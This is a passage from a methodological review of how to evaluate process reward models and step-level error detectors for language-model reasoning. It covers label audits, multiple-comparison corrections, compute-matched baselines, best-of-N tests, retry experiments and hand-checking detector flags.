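Estimating the overall error rate requires relabelling a random sample, including steps on which everyone agreed. Relabelling 40 of Hard2Verify's solutions would take about 100 hours. If 5% of the labels turned out to be wrong, the 95% interval would run from about 1% to 9%, allowing for the correlation between steps. That is imprecise but would be enough to rule out an error rate of one in seven.

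Automatic searches for wrong labels take less effort but can miss most of them. In an audit of scanned document images, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages, where an automatic method estimated 2 to 6%. The method relied on a model that was trained on the same labels and had learned the annotators' consistent mistakes. A process reward model could also learn such mistakes if its training labels came from people who overlooked the same kinds of gap in reasoning.

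### Many variants on the same records

Testing many variants on one dataset makes it likely that some gap will look significant by chance. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have a 40% risk of producing at least one. Tests that share detectors and traces aren't independent, so their combined risk is somewhat lower, but still well above 5%.

Wang and colleagues tried five moderators for their jury of large open models, which allows ten pairwise comparisons. The jury scored 82.3 with the best moderator and 78.6 with the worst. If each score has an interval of ± 3.1 and r is 0.5, this gap of 3.7 points has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that two equally good moderators would differ by at least this much about 2% of the time. That would count as significant if this were the only comparison.

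Holm's method adjusts for the other comparisons. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here 0.05/10 = 0.005. If that p-value passes, the method compares the next one with 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The largest gap between moderators has a p-value of 0.02 and fails at the first step. It would pass if r were 0.8, so we can't tell from the published scores alone whether the choice of moderator matters.

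The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the differences it accepts, which suits someone screening many prompts for a few to test further. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that applies either method to every pair of models, so a user can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

The jury's lead over Opus doesn't depend on one lucky variant. The two mixed juries of open models scored 80.2 and 80.8 with their standard moderators, and neither scored below 78.6 with any moderator tried in the debates. But a jury of three runs of the weaker Qwen3.6 27B scored only 72.5, so the result holds for juries with strong enough members. All these variants judged the same 200 traces, so they aren't independent confirmations. The smaller lead on DeltaBench is better evidence that the result carries over to other data.

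### Unequal amounts of computing

On Hard2Verify, the three-run jury with debate used 31.9 million tokens and 2,173 model calls, while Opus used 4.2 million tokens and 200 calls. At July 2026 list prices, the jury still cost much less, at $12.35 compared with $79.13. For someone choosing on price and accuracy, the jury is clearly the better option. Wang and colleagues also say the jury costs a fraction of what GPT-5.4 does, but their cost table includes Opus and not GPT-5.4.

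Testing whether the jury method makes weak models better than strong ones requires applying the method to the strong models too. One control, the union of single runs by Opus, Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GLM-5.2, comes close to this. It scored 82.0, more than 8 points above Opus alone and about level with the debating gpt-oss-120b jury. Much of the jury's lead over Opus therefore comes from comparing several pooled runs with one unpooled run. A union of three Opus runs would match the jury more closely and would cost about $237.

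The comparison between debate and the union has the same problem. Consolidation, which includes the three original runs, used 14.3 million tokens. The tokens spent on debate would therefore have been enough for at least six independent runs. A union of six runs would catch more errors than a union of three but also raise more false alarms, so it might score higher or lower than debate. Wang and colleagues leave tests with equal compute to future work.

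Huang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by plotting each method's score against the tokens it used, weighted by price. With GPT-5-mini, repeated checks improved the score more per token than longer reasoning did. Readers can use such a plot to compare methods at their own budget, rather than only at the budgets the researchers chose, as they would have to with a single score for each method.

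## Testing a detector without step labels

Most reasoning that detectors are used on has no step labels, so researchers often test detectors indirectly. They check whether a detector helps choose right answers, flags more defects in traces with wrong answers, or produces findings that help a model on a second attempt. These tests need only an answer key. Researchers can also read a sample of the flags by hand.

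### Choosing among answers

In a best-of-N test, a model writes N solutions to each problem. The detector scores every step, a fixed rule combines the step scores into one score per solution, and the solution with the highest score supplies the answer. The result is the share of problems answered correctly.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* scores each of eight solutions per problem by multiplying its step scores. Taking the most common of the eight answers, which requires no detector, was right on 66.2% of problems. At least one of the eight was right on 74.7%, which is the most any detector could achieve. The table compares four process reward models that differ in their training data.

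| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Balanced F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public data | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, the researchers' own data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model-written | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was 10 points ahead at finding the first error but only third at choosing answers. None of the four beat majority voting. Their scores span 1.6 points on best-of-8 and almost 28 on ProcessBench, so most of the difference between them doesn't show up in best-of-8. Easy problems leave hardly any room for a difference. All four scored 96.9% or 97.0% on the grade-school set, where the maximum was 98.1%.

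The two tests agree better across a wider range of detectors. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) gives both scores for eight process reward models, and the two scores put 23 of the 28 pairs in the same order. Four of the five reversals are between a Skywork model and a Qwen model. Skywork-PRM-7B beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 47.5% to 45.8% at choosing answers, despite trailing it by 31 points on ProcessBench. Two of the seven best-of-8 test sets cover programming and science, which may explain some of the disagreement.

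The results also depend on how solutions are scored and divided into steps. Qwen's 45.8% comes from ranking each solution by its lowest step score. Ranking by a kind of average instead lowered the result to 41.7%, while having a language model divide the solutions into steps raised it to 47.1%. Each change is more than half the gap between the two detectors.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. The process reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on their CPMI labels beat the one trained on Monte Carlo labels at both tasks. They also tested two simplified versions of CPMI. One rates a step only by how much it raises the probability of the right answer, and the other only by how much it lowers the probability of wrong answers. The right-answer version was worse at finding errors, scoring 15.5 on ProcessBench compared with 24.7 for the other. Its AUC was 0.419, so it gave wrong steps higher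 scores than right ones more often than not. But it chose right answers slightly more often, by 41.6% to 40.8% on competition mathematics (a lead of only four problems out of 500) and by 71.5% to 68.9% on science questions.

Outside mathematics, Qiu and colleagues tested three general process reward models on data-analysis tasks. Majority voting did better than all three, even though one of them, ThinkPRM, raised accuracy from 32.7% for a single attempt to 40.0% for the best of 16. The researchers couldn't tell why from these scores, so they examined individual steps and found that the models missed silent errors and gave low scores to harmless exploration in runs that ended in the right answer.

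### How a detector can choose well and miss the errors

Suppose a model writes three solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of the roots of x² − 6x + 8 = 0. Solution A is correct. Solution B wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x − 5) but still gets the correct sum, 6. Solution C wrongly factors it as (x − 2)(x − 3) and gets 5. The detector flags 5 as a wrong answer but doesn't check the factoring, so it catches C and misses the error in B.

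| Solution | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 5 |

The detector picks A or B and gets full credit either way. On the first-error task with a threshold of 0.5, its balanced F1 would be zero, because it passes B and flags step 3 of C when the error is in step 1.

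Real process reward models show signs of this. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that existing models often gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, and concludes that they had partly come to judge answers. A model can also do well as a judge without locating errors. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 51.1% when it gave one verdict on each whole solution and 50.3% when it judged every step.

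Best-of-N can even lower a detector's score for correctly finding an error. If only one of eight solutions has the right answer and that solution contains a wrong step, a strict detector will mark it down and may choose a solution with a wrong answer. This may be why judging every step did worse than judging whole solutions on hard problems, where few solutions are right, but did better on easier ones.

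### More flags on wrong answers

Wang and colleagues used a panel of four open models to look for defects in 1,920 raw reasoning traces from Nemotron 3 Super. The traces are 64 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, and 80% of them reach the right answer. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per trace when the answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. For fatal defects, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers.

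We would expect these results from a good detector, but a judge that only solves the problem could produce them too. The panel's prompt includes the final response, so a judge could work out its own answer, compare the two, and list some defects whenever they differ. It could cite the wrong steps every time without changing the averages. Some defects are also visible without following the mathematics. Of the 3,384 defects in the panel's breakdown by type, 254 were truncated or incomplete solutions.

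Problem difficulty could also contribute, since hard problems lead to more wrong answers and probably to longer traces, which give a detector more chances to raise false alarms. Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer traces for the same problem would remove most of this effect. To measure the effect of answer checking, researchers could give a judge only the problem and the final answer and see how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

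A stronger correlation with the final answer doesn't always mean a better detector. A judge that flags every wrong-answer trace and no right-answer trace has a perfect correlation, but it misses every error that doesn't change the answer. A perfect detector would flag those errors, so its correlation would be weaker. The 0.99 defects per right-answer trace may be real errors, false alarms or both, and an answer key can't show which.

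### Retrying with the detector's findings

The 877 traces that Wang and colleagues sent back to Nemotron come from this set and include every trace in which the panel found a defect rated above neutral. The model was right in 71.2% of retries when given only the locations of the flagged steps, and in 76.2% when given the full findings, which add descriptions and severities. Both prompts also contained the problem, the earlier trace, and an instruction to solve the problem again from scratch.

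| | Right with full findings | Wrong with full findings |
|---|---|---|
| Right with locations only | 590 | 34 |
| Wrong with locations only | 78 | 175 |

McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.00004 for the split of 78 to 34. Wang and colleagues also averaged the results by problem, to allow for similarities between traces for the same problem. By that measure, the full findings were ahead by 4.1 points (95% interval 2.3 to 6.1). Of the 29 problems with flagged traces, the full findings did better on 15, worse on one, and equally well on 13.

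Some of this advantage may come from the full findings helping the model finish. The model gave no readable answer in 49 retries when given only the locations, compared with 27 when given the full findings. That difference of 22 is half of the 44 extra right answers, though some of the missing answers might have been wrong anyway.

Because the locations are the same in both conditions, the design isolates the combined effect of the descriptions and severity ratings. It doesn't show which of the two helped, or whether the descriptions were true. Some descriptions contain a correction, because the panel's prompt asks members for the correct value or reasoning. A panel that had solved the problem could therefore reveal part of the solution, and the retry might then succeed even if the panel had misjudged the original trace.

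Wang and colleagues didn't run retries without feedback, so we can't tell whether the locations helped. The share of flagged traces with a right answer rose from 57.6% to 71.2% after the retries, but most of that rise could come from trying again. Suppose the model solves one problem in 32 of 64 attempts, and the panel flags all 32 failures and 10 of the successes. Only 24% of the flagged traces are right, but retrying them without feedback would raise that to about 50%.

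The existing data could give a rough estimate of this effect, because the 64 original attempts show how often the model solves each problem. A better test would repeat the retries with no list of steps, and again with a list of randomly chosen steps. If the random list worked as well as the panel's list, the locations would have no value for improving retries.

### Checking a sample of flags by hand

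*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* examined 90 solutions by Llama 3.1 70B that had the right final answer. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had flagged an error in each one. The researchers read the first flagged step in each solution and found a real error in 40 (44.4%).

| Content of the flagged step | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An error that the solution ignores | 32 | 35.6% |
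| An error that a later step corrects | 8 | 8.9% |
| Correct reasoning | 21 | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 | 18.9% |
| Text damaged by the division into steps | 12 | 13.3% |

In one of the justified flags, the solution includes the false claim that two circles don't meet at the origin, but still gets the right answer. In one of the unjustified flags, the step only substitutes x = 4 into an expression, and does so correctly. A better way of dividing the solutions might eliminate the 12 flags on damaged text.

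With 90 solutions, the 95% interval for the share of justified flags runs from about 34% to 55%. This share covers only solutions with a right answer. Flags on solutions with a wrong answer are probably justified more often, because nearly all of them contain an error somewhere. The researchers also chose the test sets with the largest gap between how well steps were judged and how well whole solutions were judged, which may have lowered the share.

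A check like this estimates precision but not recall, because nobody reads the steps the detector passed. Suppose a detector flags 9,000 of 300,000 steps, close to the proportion in the Nemotron traces, and half of the flags are justified. If 1% of the passed steps are wrong, the detector missed 2,910 errors and its recall is 61%, but if 3% are wrong, it missed 8,730 and its recall is 34%. Reading 300 passed steps would turn up about three errors in the first case and nine in the second, so estimating recall takes much more reading than estimating precision.

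We can still compare the recall of two detectors on the same traces by spot-checking their flags, because the total number of wrong steps is the same for both. Suppose detector A flags 200 steps and about 60% of the flags we check are correct, while detector B flags 400 and about 40% are correct. A found about 120 errors and B about 160, so B's recall is about a third higher, even though we don't know the recall of either.

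### When an indirect test is enough

A developer who wants a detector to choose answers can test it with best-of-N instead of a labelled set, since best-of-N measures that use directly. The test should use the same solution writer as the intended use, with similar problems, and include majority voting as a baseline. For a detector that will give feedback, the developer can run a retry experiment with a no-feedback condition.

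A retry experiment can also help a developer decide how many retries to run. When Wang and colleagues kept the original answers from unflagged traces and retried all 877 flagged ones with full findings, overall accuracy rose from 80.0% to 88.5%. Retrying only the 338 traces with a fatal defect raised it to 85.3%. The developer would still need to know how much accuracy improves with the same number of retries and no detector.

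Neither test can replace step labels as evidence that a detector finds wrong steps. Correlation with final answers can't either, but it is an easy way to catch a broken detector. A detector that flags as many defects in traces with right answers as in traces with wrong answers is probably broken.

A developer can check a detector's flags by hand, without a labelled set, to find out how far to trust them, for instance before deleting flagged examples from training data. To estimate how many errors would remain in the data, the developer would also have to check a random sample of the steps that the detector passed, which amounts to labelling a small test set.
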